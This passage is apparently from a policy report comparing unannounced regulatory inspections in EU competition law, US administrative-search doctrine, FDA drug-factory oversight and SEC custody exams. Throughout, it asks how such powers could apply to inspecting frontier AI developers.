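An AI regulator would be especially likely to make this kind of mistake because its suspicions would often come from current or former employees, who may want to talk informally and without a record. If the regulator interviews them and keeps no proper record, it may be unable to use anything it later finds.

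The evidence can also come from public statements rather than an insider, as it did when the Commission came to suspect Michelin and other tyre makers. According to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*, the Commission used about 500 two-word search terms to search hundreds of thousands of transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors. The Commission found many suspicious statements by tyre makers, and then had people read the main manufacturers' calls. It suspected that the companies were using phrases such as "we want to send a signal" to coordinate their prices, and raided them in January 2024.

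Michelin replied that such remarks were normal and that it had only been answering analysts' questions. The General Court held in July 2025 that the Commission needed only a plausible suspicion, even if the remarks also had an innocent explanation. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's summary of the case, the Commission's "sufficiently serious" indications need not prove an infringement, and the Commission need not reveal them in the inspection decision. If the company later gives the court reasons to doubt the indications, the court examines them itself. The court also rejected the argument that the Commission should have used a milder tool, because someone might have hidden or destroyed evidence.

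But the decision also covered a period several years before the main one, for which the Commission could rely only on the later calls. The court annulled that part. The Commission therefore could not use any evidence it had seized about those years, according to European Rubber Journal's *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case* (2025). Inspections can meet this standard. At about the same time, the General Court upheld the inspection of the fragrance maker Symrise in full, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU General Court Clarifies Scope of European Commission Dawn Raid Powers* (2025).

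An AI regulator could build a case as in Michelin, by comparing what a developer has published about a model's safety tests with how the released model behaves. A large gap might be a serious enough indication that the developer misreported the tests. Under the reasoning in Michelin, that would justify searching the records of those tests, but perhaps not the training logs of a model from three years earlier.

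The most recent judgment concerns employees' privacy. Portuguese competition officials had seized business emails with a public prosecutor's approval, and three companies argued that only a judge could give it. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Inspections by a competition authority* (2026), the court held in July 2026 that work emails count as protected communications, but that officials may seize them at business premises without a judge's prior approval. The law must strictly limit the seizure, and a court must be able to review it fully afterwards. For phones, computers and other devices that people use for both work and private life, a court or an independent administrative body must first approve any access to data that would seriously intrude on someone's private life.

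The obvious weakness of reviewing an inspection afterwards is that the judgment comes late. Michelin waited about 17 months, Deutsche Bahn more than four years and the supermarkets six. Annulment works tolerably well for cartel evidence, because the Commission can return the documents and leave them out of its case. It would help a developer less if its training methods had leaked in the meantime. There is a good argument that officials should get a judge's approval before copying such sensitive material, even where EU law does not require it.

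### The United States: a warrant without a suspect

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and requires "probable cause" for a warrant. In a criminal case, that means facts showing that a particular place probably contains evidence of a crime. Routine inspections could not meet this test, because their purpose is to find out whether anything is wrong.

On the same day in 1967, the Supreme Court ruled in favor of two men who had refused to admit inspectors without a warrant. Roland Camara had kept San Francisco housing inspectors out of his flat, and Norman See had kept a fire inspector out of his locked warehouse in Seattle. In *Camara* the court held that inspectors need a warrant if the occupant refuses entry, but it changed the requirements so that a judge can issue one if the inspection follows reasonable standards for a whole area, based for example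 on the age of the buildings or the time since the last visit. *See* extended the rule to the parts of business premises that are not open to the public.

The court soon made an exception for some industries. In *Colonnade* (1970), federal agents broke the lock of a caterer's liquor storeroom after the owner refused to open it. The court accepted that Congress could authorise inspections of the liquor trade without a warrant, because governments had long supervised that trade closely. It still ruled against the agents, because Congress had set a fine for refusing entry and had not authorised them to break in. In *Biswell* (1972), an agent inspected the locked gun storeroom of a licensed dealer in New Mexico and found two illegal sawn-off rifles. The court upheld the search, writing that "unannounced, even frequent, inspections are essential" if inspections are to be a deterrent, and that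 requiring a warrant could frustrate them. It added that people who choose to deal in guns and accept a federal licence know that inspectors will come.

The government then tried to extend this reasoning to nearly every workplace in the country. A safety inspector came to Barlow's, a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho that the agency had picked without receiving a complaint, and the owner refused to let the inspector in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the court held that the exception covered only closely regulated industries and that ordinary employers could insist on a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the court allowed inspections of mines without a warrant. A federal inspector had come to check whether a Wisconsin quarry had corrected 25 safety violations, and its president had turned the inspector away. The court upheld the inspections because mining was dangerous, the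 rules were detailed, and the law required at least two visits a year for surface mines and four for underground ones. If an owner refused entry, the government had to go to court and could not use force.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) turned the exception into a test. Police officers had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard that took cars apart, and found stolen vehicles. The court held that a closely regulated business must accept inspections without a warrant if three conditions are met:

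- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and by limiting their time, place and scope.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is the most recent of these cases and the least favourable to inspectors. A city ordinance required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The court struck it down by five votes to four because hotels could not get a neutral review of the demand before facing punishment. It also refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, noting that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards.

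### Could AI development be a closely regulated industry?

The best argument for treating AI development as a closely regulated industry comes from *Donovan v. Dewey*. The quarry's side pointed out that stone quarries had little history of federal regulation. The court answered that history could not be the only criterion, because that would exclude new industries with enormous potential safety problems, such as nuclear power. People who believe that frontier models could help someone build a biological weapon would put AI in the same category. The majority in *Patel* also gave weight to danger, and found that running a hotel posed no inherent risk to the public.

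This exception applies only to closely regulated industries. The gun dealer had a licence, the quarry had detailed safety standards, and the junkyard owner was required to have a licence and a book listing every vehicle. Anyone in the United States can train a frontier model without a federal licence. Illinois requires developers to publish a safety plan and submit to annual audits, but these duties are light by comparison. Los Angeles hotels needed licences, collected taxes and followed sanitary rules, and five justices still thought that was not enough. Under the law as it stands in late 2026, a court would therefore probably find that frontier AI development is not closely regulated.

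Congress could make AI a closely regulated industry, but it would have to license frontier developers, set specific rules for testing, security and record-keeping, and provide for regular inspections. Merely declaring AI closely regulated in a statute would not be enough. Warrantless inspections would then have to meet the *Burger* conditions. The government could easily show its interest, and careful drafting could limit the time, place and scope of visits. It would be harder to show that inspecting without a warrant is necessary. The government would argue that an engineer can delete a log in seconds. The developer would answer that a judge can approve a surprise visit without telling the developer, so officials lose nothing by seeking a warrant. I think the developer has the better argument unless inspections become so frequent that warrants are impractical, which is hard to imagine with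 only a handful of frontier developers.

### Getting a warrant without warning the company

The court said in *Barlow's* that an agency can apply for an administrative warrant ex parte, meaning that the judge hears only the agency. The company learns of the warrant when the inspectors show it at the door.

To get a warrant, the agency gives the judge a sworn statement that sets out the premises, the records it wants to see, its legal power to inspect and its reason for choosing this company. The reason can be specific evidence, such as an employee's complaint, or a general plan that picks companies by neutral criteria so that officials can't use inspections to harass companies they dislike. Workplace safety inspectors usually ask the employer for consent first and seek a warrant only if refused, but their rules let them get one beforehand if they have reason to.

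A neutral plan for choosing whom to inspect would look odd in an industry with so few companies. Suppose a law covered six developers and the regulator drew two of them by lot each year. Each developer would know it had a one in three chance of a visit that year, but it wouldn't know the date, which the regulator could also draw by lot. A judge could easily check that the regulator had followed the draw.

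Under *Patel*, officers who suspect that a hotel will tamper with its register while it challenges their demand can also guard the register until the hearing. The equivalent for an AI developer would be an order to stop all deletion and lock the relevant accounts while a judge hears the objections. This would work only if the order took effect before staff who learned of it could tamper with the evidence.

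### Records held in another country

A warrant from an American judge or a decision from the European Commission may be of little use if the records are abroad. The leading European case involves Nuctech, a scanner maker that tried to stop the Commission from accessing email accounts on its parent company's servers in China.

In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the president of the EU General Court refused to suspend the inspection. The president reasoned that EU law applies to conduct with substantial effects in the EU, so the Commission must be able to ask for information about that conduct wherever the information is held. Otherwise, companies could defeat an investigation by storing their data outside the EU. The president also found that Nuctech's Dutch and Polish subsidiaries had not explained why they could not open the mailboxes, for example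 from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. They also had not shown that Chinese criminal law applied to the data, or that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission to transfer it.

The case has since become more difficult. Crofts (2026) reports in *EU court questions Nuctech's 'accessibility' of Chinese information in FSR raid* that, at a hearing in April 2026, Nuctech said it had handed over data "under duress", and the judges asked whether how it had organised its IT system might undermine enforcement. A month later, China's justice ministry declared the Commission's demands improper and forbade any organisation or individual to help carry them out. Simmons & Simmons (2026) note in *FSR and Nuctech* that the General Court had still not ruled on the main action in mid-June, and that its ruling could affect investigations in other fields, including AI.

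What inspectors could obtain from an American developer's Dublin office depends largely on what the staff there can open. The foreign-subsidies regulation covers information that is "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection". Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) points out that the court had seen no evidence that Nuctech's subsidiaries were unable to reach the data in China. A developer could supply that evidence by giving its European staff no access to weights or training logs, which it might do anyway for security. A law could still give regulators access by making it a condition of selling the model in the EU, and by requiring the parent company as well as the local office to provide it.

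The UK Supreme Court was more cautious in 2021, when it ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel an American company with no business in the UK to produce documents it held abroad. In the United States, the CLOUD Act of 2018 settled part of the question by requiring cloud and communications companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, even if they store it overseas. Congress wrote that law mainly for criminal investigations, and it would not by itself give an AI regulator power to inspect.

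### Lawyers' letters, self-incrimination and trade secrets

The EU and the United States both protect confidential legal advice, but they differ on which lawyers are covered. In the EU, *AM&S* (1982) protects correspondence with independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, if it concerns the company's defence. *Akzo Nobel* (2010) confirmed that advice from in-house lawyers gets no protection in Commission investigations. American privilege covers in-house lawyers, and under *Upjohn* (1981) it can cover what ordinary employees tell them. If a safety researcher in San Francisco writes to the company's general counsel for legal advice about a failed test, the message is probably privileged in the United States but not in a Commission investigation. Copying a lawyer into a technical report doesn't make the report privileged in either system.

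In the EU, a company has only a limited right to avoid incriminating itself. Under *Orkem* (1989), the European Commission can make a company produce documents and answer factual questions, but cannot make it admit an infringement. *DB v Consob* (2021) gives individuals a right to silence when their answers could expose them to criminal penalties, or to administrative penalties of a similar kind. American companies have no Fifth Amendment right to silence, although their employees can refuse to answer if their answers could expose them personally to prosecution.

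Trade secrets are not grounds for keeping inspectors out in either system. Commission officials may read and copy them but must keep them confidential, and a company can go to court before the Commission discloses them to anyone else. In the United States, an official who leaks a trade secret without authority commits a crime. The Supreme Court also held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the government may owe compensation if it discloses secrets it had promised by law to protect. Developers would certainly invoke these rules to protect model weights, but they restrict only what officials do with a secret after seeing it.

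### What an AI inspection law would need

A law that gave officials the power to inspect developers without notice would need different clauses in each system.

| Issue | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A written inspection decision; a judge's approval for homes, and independent approval for sensitive data on mixed-use devices | An ex parte warrant from a judge |
| Choice of company | Serious indications of a breach, on record before the decision | Specific evidence, or a neutral plan set out in advance |
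| Scope | Named duties, models and periods; a new decision for any new suspicion | Premises, systems and records that the warrant describes |
| Refusal | Fines, and help from national authorities to enter | A court order and penalties for defying it |
| Records elsewhere | A duty on the local office and its parent to provide access | A duty to produce records the company controls, wherever it stores them |
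| Legal advice | A sealed copy until someone independent decides | Separate officials to filter out privileged files |
| Afterwards | Full court review of the decision and the visit; return or deletion of unlawful copies | A chance to challenge the warrant and recover material |

Lawyers would still disagree about several of these entries, including whether Europe's requirement of serious indications applies to routine visits. That requirement comes from cases in which the Commission already suspected an infringement, while other EU laws let officials inspect banks and drug factories routinely. A regulator would argue that safety inspections of AI developers are like the bank and drug factory inspections. A developer would reply that officials who read its staff's messages are doing what cartel investigators do, and should meet the same standard.

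The July 2026 judgment on mixed-use devices is also open to interpretation. Nearly every work laptop has something private on it, but the court required prior approval only where access would seriously intrude on private life. The case concerned a national authority, but the fundamental rights the court applied also bind the Commission, so a cautious drafter would have officials get independent approval for staff devices before the visit.

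In the United States, the consequences of an unlawful inspection are less certain than the rules for a lawful one. Courts exclude illegally obtained evidence from criminal trials, but they have been less consistent about excluding it from civil penalty cases. A regulator that only wants to stop the release of a dangerous model might be able to act on evidence that a prosecutor could not use.

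## Inspections of drug factories by the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects the factories that make drugs for the American market, and it hardly ever needs a warrant. In fiscal year 1988 it carried out more than 20,000 inspections and sought warrants for only twelve, according to Fleder, who ran the Justice Department's consumer litigation office. Courts have accepted these inspections as long as inspectors act reasonably. Companies rarely resist, because they cannot legally sell drugs from a factory if they refuse to let inspectors in.

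For decades, FDA inspectors arrived at American drug factories without notice but gave foreign factories weeks of warning, although both had to follow the same rules. Comparing the two sets of inspections can help show whether surprise matters.

### The visit and the grade

Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA officials enter factories at reasonable times. They must show their credentials and give the person in charge a written notice, but they do this on arrival, so the factory gets no advance warning. In factories that make prescription drugs, they can examine everything that bears on whether a drug breaks the law, including records, equipment and manufacturing processes. They cannot demand financial data, prices, or most sales and personnel data, and they can see research data only for certain products, such as new drugs.

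Congress set these limits for the whole industry, whereas the European Commission sets the limits of each cartel raid in a separate decision. An AI law could not simply copy Congress's limits, because they restrict access to research data, which contains much of what a developer knows about a model's safety.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes three kinds of FDA inspection in *Drug Safety* (2024). The FDA may inspect a factory before it approves a new drug, and it may inspect "for cause" after a complaint or another sign of trouble. It also carries out routine surveillance inspections, for which it ranks more than 4,000 factories by risk.

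Inspectors check the factory against detailed rules on matters such as cleaning, testing and record-keeping. A visit usually lasts three to seven days, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation. Before they leave, the inspectors must give the company a written list, called Form 483, of anything they think may break the law. The company typically has 15 days to respond before the FDA takes further action.

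The FDA then gives the inspection one of three grades. "No action indicated" means the inspectors found nothing significant. "Voluntary action indicated" means they found deficiencies, which the FDA leaves the company to correct. "Official action indicated" is the most serious grade and can lead to a public warning letter or a ban on imports from the factory. In fiscal 2019, 13 percent of drug inspections received this grade.

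### Why inspectors do not have to break in

In 2012 Congress added a rule against obstructing inspections, section 501(j). If a factory's owner delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection, drugs from that factory legally count as "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with the drugs themselves. Selling adulterated drugs is illegal in the United States, and the FDA can stop foreign ones at the border.

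FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024) gives examples of conduct that may violate the rule against delaying or limiting inspections, such as leaving inspectors in a conference room without the documents they need or producing records late without a reasonable explanation. A company is allowed to make inspectors put on protective clothing before they enter a sterile area, and to take time to translate records into English.

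The rule works without forced entry because refusing an inspection costs a company about as much as the worst thing inspectors could find. Suppose a factory sells $100 million of drugs a year in the United States, and its managers think an inspection has a 30 percent chance of leading to an import ban. Letting the inspectors in means an expected loss of $30 million in yearly sales, while turning them away puts all $100 million at risk. Managers with something to hide therefore do best to let the inspectors in and try to conceal it, and the rule does not stop them from showing false records.

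The rule also works in countries where American officials have no power to force an inspection. An Indian manufacturer can turn them away, but it would lose its American customers. European regulators could similarly bar a California developer's AI model from the EU market if the developer refused an inspection. That threat would have little effect if the developer used the model only in-house.

For inspections to be effective, a regulator also has to be willing to go without a factory's products. In 2022 three FDA inspectors arrived unannounced at a Sun Pharma factory in western India and, over two weeks, found contamination and other deficiencies. *Threat in your medicine cabinet* (Cenziper, Rose and colleagues, 2025), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the FDA still let the factory ship more than a dozen generic drugs to Americans. The FDA exempts drugs from import bans mainly to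 avoid shortages. According to ProPublica, it did not proactively tell the public which drugs were exempt, and did not routinely test them. A government that relied on one developer's model might be just as reluctant to ban it.

### Invented test results

The best-known case of falsified drug data is Ranbaxy, once India's largest drug company. A manufacturer must show that a drug stays effective until its expiry date, so it stores samples and tests them at set intervals, for example after three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy ran some of these tests on the same day or within a few days of each other, but reported them as months apart. In May 2013 it pleaded guilty to seven felonies related to falsified data, according to Eban (2019), a journalist who investigated the generic drug industry for a decade. It agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties.

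The Ranbaxy case began with Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the company who had worked on a 2004 internal review that found invented data for many drugs in many countries. Thakur resigned, contacted the FDA in 2005 and supplied internal documents, so the agency knew which products and records to examine. Even with that help, the company's guilty plea came about eight years after Thakur first contacted the agency.

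Inspectors can also find falsified data without an informant. Peter Baker inspected Indian factories for the FDA from late 2012 to early 2015. Eban's New York Times essay *Americans Need Generic Drugs. But Can They Trust Them?* (2019) describes how Baker refused guided tours, went to the quality control laboratory and searched its computers. On the second day of an early visit, to a factory owned by the Indian company Wockhardt, Baker and another inspector stopped a worker trying to sneak records out of the building in a garbage bag. The records led Baker to discover that the factory had knowingly released insulin containing metal fragments in India and other countries. Two months later the FDA banned imports from the factory, which stood to lose up to $100 million in sales.

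Many laboratory instruments save a file for every test. Their software can also keep an audit trail, which automatically records who ran, changed or deleted each test, and when. At some factories, Baker found that technicians had first run a hidden test to see how a drug would do. They then adjusted the settings and ran the test again in the official system, where the drug passed. The official results alone would show nothing wrong, but an inspector who compares them with the files on the instrument's computer can find the hidden tests, or gaps where someone has deleted them.

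Some companies had also interfered with the audit trail. At Zhejiang Hisun, a Chinese manufacturer, inspectors found in 2015 that staff had deleted test results from hard drives and that an audit trail was disabled, according to FDAnews' *OMQ's End-of-Year Review Finds Many Issues With Overseas cGMP Practices*. FDA rules require companies to control their electronic records, so the agency could act on the missing audit trail without recovering any deleted files. Of the 19 warning letters issued in 2015 about factories outside the United States, 15 cited unreliable data, according to Rx-360's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2018).

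In *FDA Form 483s From India*, Brennan (2015) reviewed 50 lists of inspectors' observations and found that most entries concerned fairly ordinary faults in paperwork or procedure, but one described staff altering official documents in front of an inspector.

An AI developer could falsify safety tests in much the same way, by running a test many times and reporting only the run that the model passed. The test logs would show the other runs, but only if the developer had kept the logs. A law could require developers to keep these logs and a record of every deletion, as drug companies must.

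### Weeks of warning abroad

The FDA gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022). It did so because American inspectors needed visas and because notice made it more likely that the right staff and records would be there. Some factories were also in remote areas with unreliable transport or in restricted economic zones where inspectors needed an escort, according to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022).

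In India, companies used the time to prepare their records and to entertain the inspectors. One FDA inspector said of the factories, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." The companies helped arrange travel and offered golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal, according to Eban. Hotel staff passed on inspectors' itineraries, and executives from different companies shared them in a WhatsApp group.

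Comparing inspection results in the United States and abroad doesn't clearly show the effect of notice, because the figures conflict. In 2025 the FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often in foreign inspections as in domestic ones, even though the foreign companies were expecting a visit. But according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*, GAO had found similar levels of deficiencies at domestic and foreign drug factories. The FDA's figure appears to cover food and medical devices as well as drugs, which may explain some of the difference.

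In fiscal years 2009 to 2014, FDA inspections were somewhat more likely to find serious problems in Asia than in the US, and much less likely to find them in Europe, according to Citeline's *Despite Globalization, Three Quarters of Serious Issues FDA Found Were in US*. European factories may have been better run, or they may have used advance notice to hide more problems. To find out which, the FDA would have to inspect similar factories in the same country with and without notice.

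### The India programme of 2014 and 2015

Altaf Lal, who became head of the FDA's India office in 2013, proposed that all inspections in India take place with little or no notice. The agency agreed in December 2013. From January 2014, companies in India got one business day's notice or less, and the FDA made the travel arrangements itself. It booked through the American embassy because staff in its India office had been leaking plans to the industry.

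The first unannounced visit, to a Ranbaxy factory in northern India, was planned for a Monday. The FDA feared the plan had leaked, so it sent Baker and a colleague on the Sunday instead. In the quality control laboratory, they found dozens of workers backdating documents. A notebook on one desk listed the records the workers still had to forge before the inspectors came. The FDA sent Ranbaxy a warning letter and banned imports from the factory.

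Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $500 million only eight months earlier, yet staff at this factory still falsified records, presumably because they thought they could get ready for an inspection in time. The visit also shows how easily surprise can be lost. The company evidently knew about Monday's inspection, and the inspectors saw the forgery in progress only because of a last-minute change of plan.

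Other visits under the programme found problems that the factories no longer had time to fix, including infestations of birds and insects and a pile of manufacturing records in a trash bin. At one factory the paperwork for sterility tests was perfect, but most of the samples did not exist. Eban calculated from FDA records that the share of inspections with the most serious grade rose by almost 60 percent under the programme.

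The FDA ended the programme in the summer of 2015 without explaining why at the time. It later told GAO that the programme lacked a sufficient protocol or criteria for evaluating it, and that the agency needed to analyse the data collected so far. Eban suspects that political pressure to approve more cheap generics played a part. FDAnews' *India Not Getting Advance Notice of Inspections, Officials Charge* reports that Indian officials also accused the FDA of inspecting factories without the Indian observers that the two countries had agreed on, which the FDA denied.

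The FDA's stated reasons justified a better study more than a return to long notice. But the agency was right that the programme could not show how much difference surprise made, because other things changed at the same time. Companies no longer helped plan the trips, and inspectors were learning from Baker to search computers instead of reading the documents that companies gave them. The Ranbaxy case had also given the agency reason to look harder at Indian factories, and it may have chosen more suspicious ones to visit.

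Baker's own results suggest that the inspector's method mattered a great deal. In India, Baker found fraudulent or deceptive data at 29 of 38 factories, or 76 percent, and some of those visits took place before the programme began. In China, which the programme never covered, Baker found such data at 38 of 48 factories, or 79 percent. Chinese factories may have had worse problems, and some of the Chinese visits may also have been unannounced. But an inspector who knows where to look can evidently find a lot even when the company has had time to prepare.

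Random assignment would have shown the effect of notice more clearly. The FDA could have randomly chosen which Indian factories due for inspection would get notice, and sent inspectors with the same training to all of them. The two groups would then have been similar on average in quality and past conduct, so any large difference in findings would probably have come from the notice.

### Too few inspectors and borrowed translators

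Unannounced inspections also require enough inspectors, and the FDA has been short of them for years. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2007) found that the agency relied on volunteers from its domestic staff for foreign inspections. Inspectors usually visited several factories on one trip, so they could not easily stay longer if they found a problem. The FDA generally did not provide translators, and inspectors sometimes had to rely on an English-speaking employee of the company they were inspecting. That employee could leave out the damaging part of a colleague's answer without the inspector knowing.

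The pandemic made the shortage worse. The FDA carried out three foreign drug inspections between March and October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years. A backlog built up, and more than 80 percent of the surveillance visits planned for fiscal 2022 were to factories that the agency had never inspected or had not inspected in five years, up from 30 percent two years earlier.

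By fiscal 2023 the total had recovered to 1,065 drug inspections, still 36 percent fewer than in 2019. The FDA had 4,743 factories to inspect, so at that rate it would take about four and a half years to visit each one once. The agency inspects riskier factories sooner, but a manager at an ordinary one could reasonably expect to go years without an inspection, announced or not.

Hiring has not solved the FDA's shortage of inspectors. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 inspectors into its main pool of about 230 positions and lost the same number. Inspectors left for reasons including constant travel, pay, workload and poor training. In June 2024, four of the FDA's seven inspector positions in India and seven of its nine in China were vacant. These vacancies make surprise inspections harder because inspectors who live in the country can set off at short notice, while those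 based in the United States may need months to get a visa and arrange travel.

The FDA can partly make up for a lack of inspectors by requesting records. Since 2012 it has had the power to demand them from a drug factory before a visit or instead of one. In a six-month pilot, requesting records in advance led to more findings but no quicker inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Pilot Finds That Advance Records Yield More Inspection Findings*. RAPS reported that eight of 13 warning letters to factories in China in fiscal 2024 resulted from records requests. These requests can show that a company has skipped required tests, but they are less likely to show that it has invented the results.

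An AI regulator would have far fewer sites to visit than the FDA, so travel and backlogs would be smaller problems. But unless it hired people who could search a developer's logs without help, it would depend on the developer's engineers, much as FDA inspectors have depended on companies' translators.

### A second attempt

Congress set aside $3.5 million of the FDA's fiscal 2021 budget for unannounced and short-notice inspections abroad, and asked the agency to try again with pilots in India and China. The FDA started in India in March 2022, this time with a plan for evaluating the results. It counts visits with 72 hours' notice or less as unannounced, and compares them with visits announced at least eight weeks ahead. A factory could backdate some records in three days, so the results may understate what visits with no notice could achieve.

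By May 2024 the agency had begun 110 unannounced and 32 announced inspections under the pilot. Two early unannounced visits in India failed because one company had gone out of business and another said it was not ready. The inspectors went to a different factory the next day. On two other visits, they found a foreign regulator already at work in the building. The FDA also decided to send inspectors in pairs for safety, which took up more of its scarce staff. A separate test of independent interpreters in China had not started.

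The FDA planned to complete about 250 announced visits and 250 surprise visits. If 13 percent of announced visits and 21 percent of surprise visits led to the most serious grade, the increase would be about 60 percent, like the one Eban calculated. The FDA would then expect about 33 of these grades from announced visits and 52 from surprise visits. Even with a difference that large, the pilot would have only about a two in three chance of producing a statistically significant result. It would also be convincing only if the FDA did not reserve surprise visits for factories it already distrusted.

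In May 2025, before the pilot was finished and after an executive order from President Trump, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said that foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". The agency also promised clearer rules for its inspectors on refusing hotels and transport from the companies they inspect.

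The expansion has raised the share of inspections that the FDA's India and China offices make without notice. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the India office made 47 percent of its 139 inspections without notice in fiscal 2025, and 87 percent of 76 in the part of fiscal 2026 for which they had figures. In the China office, the share rose from 19 percent of 192 inspections to 61 percent of 114.

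Senior FDA officials Miller and Zeta call unannounced inspections a more effective way to judge a factory's true quality, but they give only the number of inspections and don't compare what inspectors found on announced and unannounced visits. Expanding unannounced inspections may even make that comparison harder, because if the India office announces only about ten of its 76 inspections, the agency will soon have few announced ones to compare with the rest.

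### Whether findings predict quality

Finding more violations is useful only if the violations are related to product quality. The best evidence comes from medical device factories, which the FDA also inspects under section 704. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied 4,767 inspections over seven years and found that factories with worse results were more likely to recall a product later. But inspection results became less reliable as the same inspector returned to the same factory.

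They used a Cox model, a standard way to study how long it takes for something to happen. In this case it estimates

rate of recalls = baseline rate × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …),

where the x's are facts about the factory and its inspections, and the b's measure how strongly each fact raises or lowers the rate. Compared with an inspector's first visit to a factory, the rate of recalls was 21 percent higher after the second visit and 57 percent higher after the third, whatever the inspection found. If a factory had a 2 percent chance of a recall in the month after a first visit, its chance would be about 2.4 percent after the second and 3.1 percent after the third.

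Siemsen's explanation is that managers get to know the inspector and relax their standards. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports an estimate that changing inspectors could prevent about 100 recalls a year for an extra $800,000 in travel costs, or about $8,000 per recall prevented.

The estimate assumes that familiarity causes the extra recalls, but the FDA did not assign inspectors at random and may have sent the same person back to factories that it knew had problems. The figure for third visits is also based on only 171 inspections, according to the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*. Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality too, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

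A congressional analysis of FDA records from 2014 to 2024 found that some inspectors reported problems at almost every factory they visited while others rarely did, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *10 companies hit by FDA's 2025 inspection crackdown*. Some of this difference may be due to which factories the agency sent them to. But if results depend heavily on the inspector, a clean result is weak evidence that the factory has no problems.

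Headquarters can also change the grade that inspectors recommend. Eban obtained records showing that between 2013 and 2018 the FDA downgraded more than 100 Indian factories from the most serious grade to the middle one, which let them keep selling to Americans. A downgrade may be fair if the company has since fixed the problem, but it may also reflect pressure to keep cheap drugs on the market.

Research by In Joon Noh, George Ball and others found that serious side effects were significantly more common with generic drugs made in India than with equivalent American ones, according to a 2025 summary by Seoul National University. Ball thinks that announcing inspections in advance may help foreign manufacturers hide problems, SciTechDaily reports. However, Indian and American factories differ in many ways besides the notice they get, so the study cannot show how much unannounced inspections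 would help.

Rotating inspectors would be a cheap precaution for an AI regulator too, but it would be difficult to sustain. With half a dozen frontier developers and perhaps a dozen people qualified to inspect them, the inspectors and the developers' staff would all know each other within a few years.

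## On-site inspections of banks, investment firms and auditors

Bank examiners know the people they inspect even better than drug inspectors do. American law requires an on-site examination of most banks every 12 or 18 months, and government examiners are stationed inside the largest ones. In the euro area, large banks have planned their inspections together with the supervisor since the European Central Bank took over that role in November 2014, according to *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2020) by Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues. Finance therefore mostly shows what officials can learn on site with access to a company's files, and only occasionally what they gain by arriving unannounced.

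### Surprise visits by accountants

The clearest example of surprise inspection in finance involves investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's savings. Under American law, an adviser who can withdraw a client's money has "custody" of it, even if a bank holds the account. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has had a custody rule since 1962. The rule requires many advisers with custody to hire an independent accountant for a surprise examination once a year.

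The adviser hires the accountant, but the accountant chooses the date of the examination, does not announce it, and is supposed to vary it from year to year, according to GAO's *Investment Advisers* (2013). The accountant then checks that the clients' assets are at a bank or broker, in the right accounts and in the right amounts. Under the SEC's final rule in the Federal Register (2010), an accountant who finds a material discrepancy must tell the SEC within one business day. An accountant who resigns or loses the contract must explain why within four business days, which makes it harder for an adviser to quietly dismiss an accountant for raising concerns.

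These visits are cheap. About 1,300 of the nearly 10,000 advisers registered with the SEC were subject to them in April 2013, and the 12 that GAO selected for review had paid between $3,500 and $31,000 each. One reason is that the accountant only has to check that the assets are there, not whether the investments were wise or even whether the adviser charged the correct fee. An inspector who checked only whether an AI developer was running the same model that it had tested would have a similarly narrow job, much smaller than judging whether the model was safe.

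Accountants' surprise visits to investment advisers were sometimes predictable. In 2013 SEC staff reported that some accountants had come at the same time each year, according to Reinhart's *SEC Alert Highlights Common Deficiencies in Compliance with the Custody Rules*. InvestmentNews' *SEC seeks to nip new Madoffs in bud* reported that the visits were "too often" planned. The adviser pays the accountant and can hire another one next year, so the accountant has a reason to choose a week that suits the adviser.

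The SEC lets an adviser that runs an investment fund skip the surprise examination if an approved auditor checks the fund's accounts every year and the investors receive the results. The adviser knows when the auditor will come but cannot anticipate which transactions the auditor will test. An AI regulator could similarly announce a visit but choose only on arrival which test runs to examine, although a developer could still use the notice to delete a few bad ones.

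### What the examinations missed at Madoff's firm

For decades, Bernard Madoff told clients he was trading shares for them while he paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, investors lost more than $50 billion according to GAO, though much of that was profit that never existed. A surprise examination is designed to catch this kind of fraud, because an accountant who asked to see the shares would have found none.

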